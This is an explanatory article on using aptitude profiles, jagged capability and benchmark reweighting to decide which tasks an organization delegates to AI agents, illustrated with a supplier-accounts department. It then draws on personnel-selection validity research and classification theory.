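# Aptitude profiles for deciding which tasks an organization delegates to AI agents

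## What it means to delegate a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a company's databases. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. An agent works toward a goal, while a chatbot just answers a question. The agent picks an action, such as opening a file or running a search, reads the result and picks the next action, until it finishes, gets stuck or stops to ask a person something. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the tools and instructions and records the steps so far.

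There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. That is broader than the definition above, since it includes a system that does one database lookup. Whether a task takes several steps matters to an organization because a mistake in an early step can carry into all the later ones, and a person who checks only the final result may never see where the mistake was made.

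Agents already do a great deal of work at the companies that use them most: at Anthropic itself, as Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report, interactive agents were working six hours for every employee hour by August 2026, while code per person and sales per representative rose. Elsewhere use is patchier. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, against a flat 22 percent at smaller ones. (These are employees answering for their employers, 1,719 of them in 97 countries, so the figures are not a count of firms, as Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out.)

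A department that pays a company's suppliers, for example, does four kinds of work. Its clerks read incoming invoices, which arrive as PDFs, scans and occasionally photographs, and enter the amounts and bank details into the accounts system. They draft routine replies to suppliers who ask when they will be paid. They match each invoice to its order and to the warehouse's record of what arrived. They also resolve disputes, such as when a supplier bills for 500 valves but the warehouse counted 460.

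A manager who has watched a new clerk read two hundred invoices without error can fairly safely infer that the clerk can also match them to orders. The same inference is much less safe with an AI agent, but a manager might well make it because both tasks are office work on the same documents, often done by the same clerk.

The department also has less experience from others to learn from than a software team would. In Anthropic's data from around the start of 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), while finance and customer service accounted for a few percent each. The sample somewhat exaggerates software's lead, because programming agents make many calls per job.

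### Tools, advice and delegation

Delegating a task to an AI agent means giving it the task together with some authority to act, while a person or organization stays responsible for the result. This differs from using a tool or asking for advice. A clerk who sorts a spreadsheet is using a tool, which performs only the operation the clerk chooses. A clerk who asks a chatbot whether a disputed invoice looks payable is asking for advice. The advice may be wrong, but nothing happens until the clerk acts on it, whereas an agent posts the entry or sends the email itself.

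Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegating a job involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work, so someone has to be accountable for the outcome. They place delegation between the simple subroutine, which needs some care but has a very limited scope, and the fully autonomous agent, which can pursue any sub-goal without asking permission. They say good delegation also needs clear roles and boundaries, clarity about what the delegator wants, and a way to establish trust.

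"Clear the invoice backlog" is a poor instruction because it leaves open whether the agent may write to suppliers, whether it may approve payments and up to what amount, and what it should do with an invoice that matches no order. A clerk would fill most of those gaps from experience of the office, or ask. An agent may fill them too, but the department has no particular reason to assume it will fill them the same way.

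Asking an agent for advice can also turn into delegation more easily than it seems. In a randomized trial, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), analysts went along with whichever option the researchers had assigned the agent to favor 86 percent of the time. If a department has a person approve every payment, and that person approves whatever the agent proposes, the department has in effect delegated the payments, whether or not anyone meant to.

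### Why the organization stays responsible

An agent has no money to pay damages and no job to lose, so someone else bears the consequences of its mistakes. The chatbot on Air Canada's website gave wrong information about a fare to a customer, who relied on it when he bought a last-minute ticket. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia read the airline's defense as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's.

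If a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer, it should arguably also be responsible for what the software does to that customer's account. However, one small-claims ruling about a chatbot that gave out information doesn't settle the law on agents that move money.

Singapore's government takes the same position in guidance specifically on agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a framework that recommends technical and other safeguards and emphasizes that humans are ultimately accountable. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organizations remain legally accountable even though compliance is voluntary, and the framework covers those that use a third party's agents as well as those that build their own. So if the accounts department buys its invoice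 agent from a vendor, it may be able to complain to the vendor about an error, but it still owes the supplier the right amount.

### Aptitude profiles

Most public information about what AI systems can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Researchers usually report a system's result on a benchmark as a single number, such as 85 percent. An aptitude profile, which some papers call a capability profile, instead gives an estimate of the agent's level on each of several abilities.

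Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a high jumper to explain the difference between knowing an ability level and knowing a success rate. An athlete who reliably clears two metres and no more can be expected to fail at three. Knowing only that the athlete cleared 85 percent of past attempts is little help in predicting the next jump without also knowing how high the bars were. The height of the bar corresponds to the task demand, meaning how much of a given ability a task requires. Prunty and colleagues list 18 abilities, including working memory and theory of mind (working out what other people know and want), and grade the demand for each from 0, where the task doesn't use the ability at all, to 5, a level that only a small minority of people would reach.

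They admit the analogy is simplistic, and real agents don't fail at one exact height. But it suggests what to look for in the accounts department. Reading a crumpled delivery note requires perception. Matching it to an order requires keeping track of several quantities across several records, and handling a dispute depends partly on understanding what the supplier believes happened. An agent could be strong on one of these and weak on another, and an average would hide the difference.

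Employers rarely need to write such a profile for a person. They can concentrate on what distinguishes candidates, such as expertise or personality, because nearly all adult applicants can perceive, reason and communicate at an ordinary level. Prunty and colleagues argue that it isn't safe to assume the same of an AI system. An agent may lack an ability so basic that nobody thought to list it among the job's requirements.

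They also think predictable failure matters more than a high success rate, because predictable errors are easier to staff for. Suppose one agent gets 90 percent of invoices right and nearly all its errors are on handwritten ones. A clerk can process the handwritten ones. If another agent gets 97 percent right but its errors follow no pattern anyone can find, somebody has to check every invoice, or the company has to accept that 3 percent are wrong without knowing which.

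### Jaggedness and where the word comes from

Jaggedness is uneven ability across tasks that people would expect to be about equally hard. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a working paper on an experiment in which management consultants worked with and without GPT-4. The frontier is the boundary of what AI can do, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard fall on both sides of it.

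The meaning of "jagged frontier" has shifted slightly. The 2023 abstract of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* distinguished tasks that AI does easily from similar-looking tasks beyond its capability. The version published in *Organization Science* in March 2026 distinguishes tasks where AI assistance improves people's work from tasks where it makes their work worse. This matters for delegation because a result about consultants using an AI assistant depends partly on how they used it, and doesn't directly show how well an agent would do the same task alone.

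Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a social media post on 25 July 2024. He used it to describe models that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. In *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) reproduces the exchange and concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's phrase. The observation is older than either phrase. Hans Moravec remarked in 1988 that high-level reasoning was easier for machines than basic perception.

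*How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes a post in which Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Because of that correlation, the accounts manager can reasonably expect a clerk who reads invoices well to match them well.

People are uneven too, of course. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore define jaggedness relative to the human pattern: a model with the same peaks and valleys as people in general counts as smooth. To measure it, they take the model's score x on each task, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

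z = (x − μ) / σ

Each z value is capped at a limit such as plus or minus 3, so that one score far above human level doesn't outweigh the rest. The list of z values is the jaggedness profile, and its standard deviation is the jaggedness index.

The worked example uses two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, and its index fell to 0.91. The example does little more than show the arithmetic, particularly since the mathematics comparison is with experts. Even an index of zero wouldn't be a reason to delegate to an agent, because an agent equally bad at everything would have the same index. A department choosing what to delegate needs the profile because the index doesn't show which tasks the agent is weak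 at.

Any profile also goes out of date. Metz reports that by April 2026 developers had closed many of the gaps that Karpathy and other critics had noticed one or two years before. The remaining gaps may be harder to guess, since developers can most easily fix the ones people have noticed. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz, "There are gaps, and we don't always know where the gaps are."

### Three decisions

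Companies are already reorganizing jobs around these uneven abilities. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude, interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved changing people's roles. One approach was to move people toward "the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish" (quoted in Cawley, *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, 2026). To do that, a company has to know which tasks those are. It also has to make two decisions that the agent's ability doesn't settle.

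An organization can judge whether an agent can do a task by comparing the agent's aptitude profile with the task's demands. Whether anyone can tell when the agent has failed depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking the outcome. How much authority the agent should get depends heavily on reversibility, or how far anyone can undo what it did. Their examples are close to accounts work: drafting an email is reversible, unlike sending it, and flagging a database entry is reversible, unlike deleting the database.

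For the supplier-accounts department, the three decisions might look like this:

| Task | What the agent must do well | How a mistake comes to light | Authority it would need to finish alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading invoices | Get amounts and bank details off a messy scan | A clerk compares the entry with the document | Write to the accounts system |
| Drafting routine replies | Find the payment date and word an answer | A clerk reads the draft | Send email in the company's name |
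| Matching invoices to orders | Reconcile prices, quantities and part deliveries | Often only when a supplier or auditor objects | Clear an invoice for payment |
| Resolving supplier disputes | Weigh the contract, the records and the supplier's story | Possibly never, as a bad settlement can look reasonable | Grant a credit or refuse to pay |

How well an agent performs a task does not by itself determine whether an organization should delegate it. A mediocre agent may be useful for drafting replies if a clerk reads each one before it goes out. A very good agent may still be the wrong choice to settle disputes alone if its rare bad settlements are expensive and nobody would notice them. Checking also takes time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

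Organizations seem to have been cautious so far about giving AI agents authority. In Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. Claude itself made those classifications, and each call counts equally, so a payment to the wrong bank account would count the same as opening a file.

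## Why an average score misleads an organization

A benchmark average depends on how often the agent fails at each type of task and on how many tasks of each type the benchmark happens to include. An organization delegates its own mix of tasks, so its error rate can be quite different from the benchmark's, even if the agent fails at each type as often as it did in testing.

Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of invoice readings wrong, 2 percent of routine replies, 5 percent of invoice matches and 30 percent of supplier disputes. (The numbers are invented.) A benchmark with equal numbers of each would show an average error rate of 9.5 percent. In a department where disputes make up 60 percent of the tasks, the same agent would fail 19.3 percent of the time. The difference between the two is

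gap = Σ (own share − benchmark share) × error rate

where Σ means adding up over the task types.

| Task | Error rate | Benchmark share | Department's share | Contribution to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading invoices | 1% | 25% | 10% | −0.15 points |
| Drafting routine replies | 2% | 25% | 10% | −0.30 points |
| Matching invoices to orders | 5% | 25% | 20% | −0.25 points |
| Resolving supplier disputes | 30% | 25% | 60% | +10.50 points |
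| Total | | 9.5% average error | 19.3% average error | +9.8 points |

Few departments have such a high share of disputes, though one could if ordinary software cleared the easy invoices first. A department with 60 percent readings, 20 percent replies, 15 percent matches and 5 percent disputes would have an error rate of 3.25 percent, so the benchmark can also overstate the error rate.

The differences in share always add up to zero, so if the agent failed equally often at everything, the gap would be zero whatever the mix. The mix matters only because abilities are jagged. The gap can't exceed the total share that moves from one type of task to another, times the difference between the worst and best error rates. Here that limit is 35 percent of 29 points, or about 10.2 points, so the example is close to the worst case.

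A different mix of tasks can also change which agent is the better choice. A second agent that fails 10 percent of the time at every task scores slightly worse than the first on the benchmark, but it would make about half as many errors in the dispute-heavy department.

### Reweighting a benchmark

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, recommends that an organization multiply the benchmark score in each domain by that domain's share of its own work, which usage logs can supply, and add up the results. This requires separate scores for each type of task. Where a publisher gives only an average, Gans suggests that it at least report how widely error rates vary between domains. If they vary widely, the average may be far off for some users, but users can't tell from the spread how far off it is for them.

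The mix of tasks in agent benchmarks is very different from the mix in the economy. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to sort tasks from 43 agent benchmarks into the occupational categories of a US government database. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6 percent of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4 percent of the examples and legal work for 0.3 percent, although Wang and colleagues classed 88 and 70 percent of the work in those fields, respectively, as digital. They attribute the skew largely to convenience, because designers favor tasks that are easy to specify and check. These are national figures, and a department can't infer from task shares alone whether its own error rate will be higher or lower than the published one.

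Reweighting also assumes that the agent fails as often on the department's disputes as it did on the benchmark's disputes. If it doesn't, the gap has a second part:

Σ own share × (error rate at work − error rate on the benchmark)

For example, if the agent gets 15 percent of matches wrong at work instead of 5 percent, the 19.3 rises by 2 points, and no reweighting of the benchmark would show that increase.

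There is some reason to expect the second part to be positive. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work for the research group Epoch AI. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained. A benchmark task about a dispute would probably include the contract and the delivery record, whereas someone in the accounts department may have to find them first.

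*Position*, a 2026 conference paper on clinical AI, reports that many systems that were accurate on past cases failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results brought real clinical benefits. In an article for the World Economic Forum, Teo describes controlled tests of a company system for handling supplier invoices, in which the most capable and most expensive configuration performed worst. A buyer who went by overall capability would have picked that configuration, though one system can't show how common this is.

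A benchmark may also contain few examples of the tasks a particular organization most needs to know about, so the measured error rates on those tasks are imprecise. If a benchmark contains only 20 disputes, an observed error rate of 30 percent has a standard error of about 10 points. In a department where disputes are 60 percent of the work, that alone makes the reweighted average uncertain by about 6 points.

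### Gans's model of uneven reliability

The calculation so far takes the error rates as given. Gans's model is an attempt to explain why they would be uneven, and why users might encounter high error rates more often than a benchmark suggests.

The model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. The answers change along the line as a Brownian motion, a kind of random walk, so the answers to two tasks at distance d differ by a random amount with variance d. The farther apart two tasks are, the less reliable the answer to one is as a guide to the answer to the other.

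The AI system knows the correct answer at certain points on the line. These lie at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For any other task, the system draws a straight line between the known answers on either side and reads off its guess. If the nearest known points are a and b, the expected squared error for a task at x is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is a sixth of the gap's length.

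Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8. An engineer who averages the two spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 20 percent of the distance on the short span and 80 percent on the long one, so the walker's average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In general, the walker's average is the engineer's average times 1 + CV², where CV (the coefficient of variation) is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. With pylons at random positions, CV is 1 and the walker's average is twice the engineer's.

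A benchmark with one test for each gap is like the engineer's measurement, and the system's daily users are like the walker.

To work out when adoption pays, Gans sets the value of using the system on a task at

U = 1 − σ²(x) / q

and the value of not using it at 0. Here q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high if mistakes are cheap or easy to catch and low if they are expensive. A "blind" user can't tell where in the gaps a task falls, and so has to use the system for everything or for nothing. With known points at random positions, the average error over tasks is 1/(3λ), so blind adoption pays if and only if

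q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Someone who reasoned from the average gap would get 1/(6λ) instead, and would adopt a system with only half the coverage it needs.

In the bridge example, q = 1 means tolerating an average span of 6 metres. The engineer's average error is 5/6, or 0.83, so management buys the system. The staff face an average error of 6.8/6, or 1.13, so they lose an average of 0.13 on each task they delegate. Gans shows that whenever coverage is uneven, there is always a range of systems that pass the benchmark but are not good enough for the people who have to use them.

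### Why scaling leaves the unevenness in place

Gans treats scaling, meaning more training data and computing power, as an increase in λ. Doubling the number of pylons per metre shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Errors halve, but the walker still walks 80 percent of the distance on the longer spans, and the average span the walker is on is still 1.36 times the engineer's figure.

In the model, performance stays uneven after scaling, but only relative to the average. With q = 1, the largest error on the new bridge is exactly 1, in the middle of a 4-metre span, and the user would no longer do better to keep any task. With pylons at random positions, a few gaps will always be too long, but they become rarer as λ rises. An organization with a fixed tolerance for error could eventually stop worrying about most of them.

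The result also assumes that new pylons are placed at random. A developer who knew where the longest gap was could do much better. On the original two-span bridge, adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span cuts the walker's average error from 1.13 to 0.6, while adding it in the middle of the 2-metre span would cut the error only to 1.1. A benchmark that counts each span once would show the same improvement in both cases, so developers trying to raise their scores have little reason to look for the long gaps.

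### The value of knowing where the agent is reliable

Now suppose the user can see the pylons. With q = 1, every task in the 2-metre span is worth delegating, and so are the tasks within 1.17 metres of either end of the 8-metre span. A user who delegates only those tasks hands over about 43 percent of the work. Averaged over all tasks, including the ones kept back, that user gains 0.24 per task, while a user who can't see the pylons loses 0.13 with the same system. In Gans's model, knowing where the pylons are always has some value, though less as the system improves, because there are fewer tasks to avoid.

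Gans calls this kind of knowledge calibration, but calibration more often means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate. An agent that reported 90.5 percent confidence on every task in the equal-shares benchmark would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence scores wouldn't help the department decide which tasks to keep. The user on the bridge needs discrimination, which means confidence scores that separate likely successes from likely failures.

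Without good signals of this kind, users have to find out by testing. Gans models a user who always tests the task whose reliability they are least sure of, and who gets a somewhat noisy result each time. After t tests, the largest uncertainty left anywhere on the user's map is at most

4σₙ²γₜ / (t − t₀)

Here σₙ² is the noise in a single test, t₀ is the number of tests needed to bring the uncertainty down to that level, and γₜ is the most that t tests could reveal about the whole map. When tasks can differ in more ways, γₜ grows faster and learning is slower. Under a standard assumption about how smoothly reliability varies (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2), and ignoring logarithmic terms, halving the limit takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect and about 20 times as many if they differ in ten. Reading invoices from a few regular suppliers is probably closer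 to the first case, and disputes are probably closer to the second.

The theorem sets an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains after careful testing. This guarantees a minimum amount of learning but doesn't prove that nobody could learn faster, so Gans's description of the theorem as "a speed limit on mastery" isn't quite right.

Caution can also stop an organization from learning what its agent can do. Suppose the department takes disputes away from its agent after a few bad settlements, and a later version of the agent handles them well. If staff see results only for the tasks they still delegate, they won't find out about the improvement. Gans proves that improvements of this kind make no difference to users until they try something unfamiliar. The proof assumes that updates never make the system worse at anything, and that results on one task carry no information about tasks more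 than a certain distance from it.

### The revised version

The model described above dates from January 2026. Gans (2026) has since revised the argument in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, to center on the difference between a benchmark's mix of tasks and an organization's. The new abstract, in place by June, omits the scattered points of knowledge and the inspection paradox. It states that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organization's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

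An average score overstates how well an agent will do in a department if hard tasks make up a larger share of the department's work than of the benchmark, as in the formula for the gap. A department can spend most of its time on disputes, which are hard, and the agent would still do better there than on a benchmark consisting entirely of disputes.

In the January model, users always do at least as badly as the benchmark suggests, because 1 + CV² is never less than 1. With an arbitrary mix of tasks, they may do better, like the department with a 3.25 percent error rate. The revised claim is weaker and therefore easier to believe. It also leads to more practical advice. Gans considers when an organization should audit its task mix before committing to a system, and says that providers should report performance by task category.

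### How well the assumptions hold

The finding that users face larger gaps than the average suggests depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. Real work is concentrated on common tasks, and developers have probably trained their systems most heavily on those. If so, users spend much of their time on tasks close to what the system does well. Suppose a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, for an average of 5 metres. Someone who spends 90 percent of the distance walked on the 2-metre spans encounters an average span of only 2.6 metres. Some benchmarks also don't count each gap just once. Gans notes that Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models on prompts from its own users, comes closer to measuring the gaps users encounter. The doubling under random coverage follows from the assumptions of the theoretical model, so it shouldn't be used to correct the score on an actual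 benchmark.

Real tasks also differ in many ways at once. An invoice can have an unusual layout, language, currency or history. Gans shows that the inspection paradox still holds in more than one dimension, because a random task is more likely to fall in a large empty region than a small one. But how much the error grows depends on the shape of the regions, and the factor 1 + CV² may not apply.

Users can notice to some extent when an AI system is often wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI-made diagrams at rates of 10, 30 or 50 percent and observed how 577 people responded. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Noticing frequent errors gives users some protection, but they need to know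 much more to decide which tasks to keep.

Unevenness can also come from sources other than random gaps in knowledge. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small neural networks on an artificial game in which each board has five totals, and only the first matters for predicting what comes next. After training, a simple classifier could read the first total from a network's internal state 97 to 98 percent of the time, against 5 to 10 percent for the others. The networks had mostly learned what the training task required. Their average error was tiny, but on some constructed sequences their probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points.

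Many of the misread boards were close to a cutoff between two categories, so these failures are easier to look for than random ones. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. If they do, the accounts department might check borderline cases first, such as a delivery that falls just short of the order.

Gans gives no estimate of λ, q or CV for any actual system, and acknowledges that standard leaderboards don't reveal CV. The model also covers only single answers. It doesn't account for an agent that misreads a quantity in its first step and bases the next ten steps on it, or for one that notices it is stuck and asks a clerk. An organization can get its task shares from its own records, but it needs to test the agent on each type of task to get the error rates, preferably using its own documents.

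## What personnel selection research teaches about matching ability to work

For about a century, employers have used short tests to predict how well people will do a job, and psychologists have checked many of those predictions against people's later performance. An organization choosing AI agents has a similar problem and can borrow some of the method.

A personnel psychologist starts with a job analysis, a study of what the work involves and what it requires of whoever does it. The psychologist then chooses predictors, such as tests or interview questions, that should relate to those requirements. Finally, the employer validates the predictors by comparing people's scores with how well they perform. In the supplier-accounts department, the job analysis might show that part deliveries cause most of the difficulty. A suitable predictor would be a test using thirty past invoices, some with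 planted errors. The employer could validate it by comparing new clerks' scores with their error rates a year later.

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts later performance. Psychologists usually give it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. A candidate who scores two standard deviations above average on a test with a validity of 0.4 should, on average, perform 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above average at work. But individuals vary widely around that average. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two random candidates is the better worker only about 63 percent of the time. An employer that hires hundreds of people can gain a lot from those odds, but a company choosing a single agent might easily pick a weaker one.

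### Two sets of estimates

For more than two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 paper by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which summarized meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many separate studies). Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set those figures beside the revised ones they had published in 2022:

| Predictor | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end in 2022 |
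| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biodata (scored questions about a person's past) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work-sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
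| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions, now have the highest average validity. But their validity varies so much between settings that Sackett and colleagues would rather describe it as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24. They suggest that a cautious employer might prefer biodata, which has a slightly lower average validity but a higher low end (the value that validity should exceed in 90 percent of settings).

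The estimated validity of general mental ability has fallen further since. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts it at 0.22 in studies from this century. Of two random candidates, the higher scorer would be the better worker 67 percent of the time at a validity of 0.51, 60 percent at 0.31 and 57 percent at 0.22.

Most of the predictors at the top of the 2022 list are specific to a job. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for sampling the work itself instead of testing for abilities that someone judges relevant to it. Interviews and job knowledge tests have a clear advantage over general ability, but work samples lead it by only 0.02 in the 2022 figures. Work samples also suit only candidates who already have the skills, which rules them out for many entry-level jobs.

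### The dispute over range restriction

Much of the fall comes from a change in how Sackett and colleagues handled range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will be bunched together, and the correlation between score and performance among them will be lower than it would have been among all the applicants. Employers want the figure for applicants, so researchers adjust the correlation upward. In the simplest case, where the company hired on the test itself, the adjustment is

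corrected validity = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores.

Researchers seldom know U. They can calculate it in studies that tested applicants and followed them after hiring, but about 80 percent of validity studies tested people who already had the job and had been hired by some other means. Earlier meta-analyses took U from the studies that had it and applied it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues argue that this overcorrects. Hiring by interview, for example, restricts the range of test scores only to the extent that interview ratings correlate with them, and the correlation is usually too weak to matter much. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound estimate of U.

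In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object that range restriction shouldn't be treated as zero just because its amount is unknown. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national test norms, reduced a little because applicants for one job are more alike than the whole workforce. In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) complain that the case for the lower figures is conceptual and should be empirical.

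Both sides cite a 1984 meta-analysis. Oh and colleagues quote its finding that studies of existing employees and studies that follow people over time give roughly equal validities. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, point out that the rest of that sentence reports higher validities for both than for studies in which the employer used the test to hire. For cognitive tests, the average validity was 0.34 in studies of existing employees, 0.30 in studies that followed people over time when the employer hadn't used the test to hire, and 0.26 when it had. Sackett and colleagues would expect this pattern, though the studies may also have differed in other ways.

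Sackett and colleagues also have new evidence on U. Hunter estimated it at about 1.5 for a large set of government studies of general ability, which raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36. From a later reanalysis of the same studies, Sackett and colleagues get about 1.16, which raises 0.25 to only 0.29. When they applied Hunter's method to a newer set of studies covering some 38,000 people, they got about 1.06. This seems a fairly good answer to the complaint about evidence, at least for cognitive tests.

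Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point out that most of the figures describe how well a test predicts supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may not know how well someone does the core tasks. In one set of studies they reanalyzed, general ability correlated 0.49 with performance on hands-on tests of the job and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues largely accept this criticism and say their conclusions concern ratings of overall performance.

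Cucina and Hayes's distinction probably matters more for agents than the size of the correction does. The accounts department could validate a test of its agent against the clerks' opinions of it or against the number of entries it gets right. The test might predict one well and the other badly.

### Selection and classification

All of these figures concern selection, which means ranking candidates for one job. Classification means deciding which of several jobs each person should do. A good test for selection can be useless for classification. If a general test predicts that Ana will be better than Ben at every job by the same margin, it doesn't help decide which of them should read invoices and which should handle disputes.

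Brogden (1959), in *Efficiency of Classification as a Function of Number of Jobs*, worked out how much an organization can gain by classification. Johnson, Zeidner and Leaman (1992), in *Improving Classification Efficiency by Restructuring Army Job Families*, explain the result. Suppose an organization estimates how well each person would do in each of m jobs, and gives everyone the job with that person's highest estimate. Compared with assigning people at random, average performance rises by

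gain = R √(1 − r) f(m)

The gain is measured in standard deviations of job performance. R is the average validity of the estimates. The letter r now stands for the average correlation between the estimates for different jobs, so it is high when people who look good for one job also look good for the others. The last term, f(m), is the expected value of the highest of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two jobs, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

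The square root comes from splitting each estimate into two parts. One part, g, is the same for every job, and the other, s, is specific to the job. The estimate for job j is then

R (√r g + √(1 − r) sⱼ)

Moving a person from one job to another doesn't change g, so the organization can only pick the job where the person's s is highest. That highest s averages f(m), and multiplying f(m) by R √(1 − r) gives the formula.

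With R = 0.5 and four jobs, the gain is about 0.16 standard deviations when r is 0.9, and 0.36 when r is 0.5. Even at r = 0.8, an organization gets 45 percent of the gain it would get if the estimates were unrelated. Real gains could be higher or lower, because Brogden assumed that the estimates are equally valid for every job, that every pair of jobs has the same r, and that the pool of people is very large.

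### General and specific abilities in people

An old argument about human abilities partly determines whether r is low enough to make classification worthwhile. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general mental ability, or g. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) argued that g predicts job performance better than any other ability or trait. A series of influential papers also found that tests of specific abilities rarely improved predictions much once a general score was available. *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* (2017) attributes a premature decline in research on specific abilities to those papers. *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, an updated meta-analysis, suggests that specific abilities added little because researchers had mostly tested the ones closest to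 general ability.

The US military has the most practical interest in the question, because it has to place large numbers of recruits in many different jobs. Johnson and colleagues argue that researchers who dismissed specific abilities used the wrong measure, which was how much specific tests add to validity (R in Brogden's formula). Specific tests can also lower r. Suppose an organization has only a general score, with a validity of 0.5 in each of four jobs. Then r is 1 and the gain from classification is zero. If adding specific tests leaves validity at 0.5 but lowers r to 0.9, the gain rises to 0.16 standard deviations.

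Johnson and colleagues tested the idea by simulating recruits whose scores had the same statistical properties as real Army data and assigning them to jobs under different rules. The Army was combining its aptitude tests into nine scores, one for each family of jobs. When the simulation instead used every test to estimate performance in each family, the gain from classification rose by 133 percent. A separate simulation of 18 jobs, with 20 additional tests and 12 redrawn job families, gave a gain 299 percent above that of the Army's system. *Selecting predictors for maximizing the classification efficiency of a battery*, another simulation on Army data, also found larger gains from using more tests and from choosing tests that predict differences in performance between jobs.

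These gains are in the predicted performance of simulated recruits. A real recruit may turn down the best-matched job or find that it has no vacancies. Still, the simulations show that classification can raise predicted performance even when the general factor is strong. Johnson and colleagues cite an analysis of Army data in which the general factor accounted for 79 percent of the variance and six further factors still distinguished between jobs.

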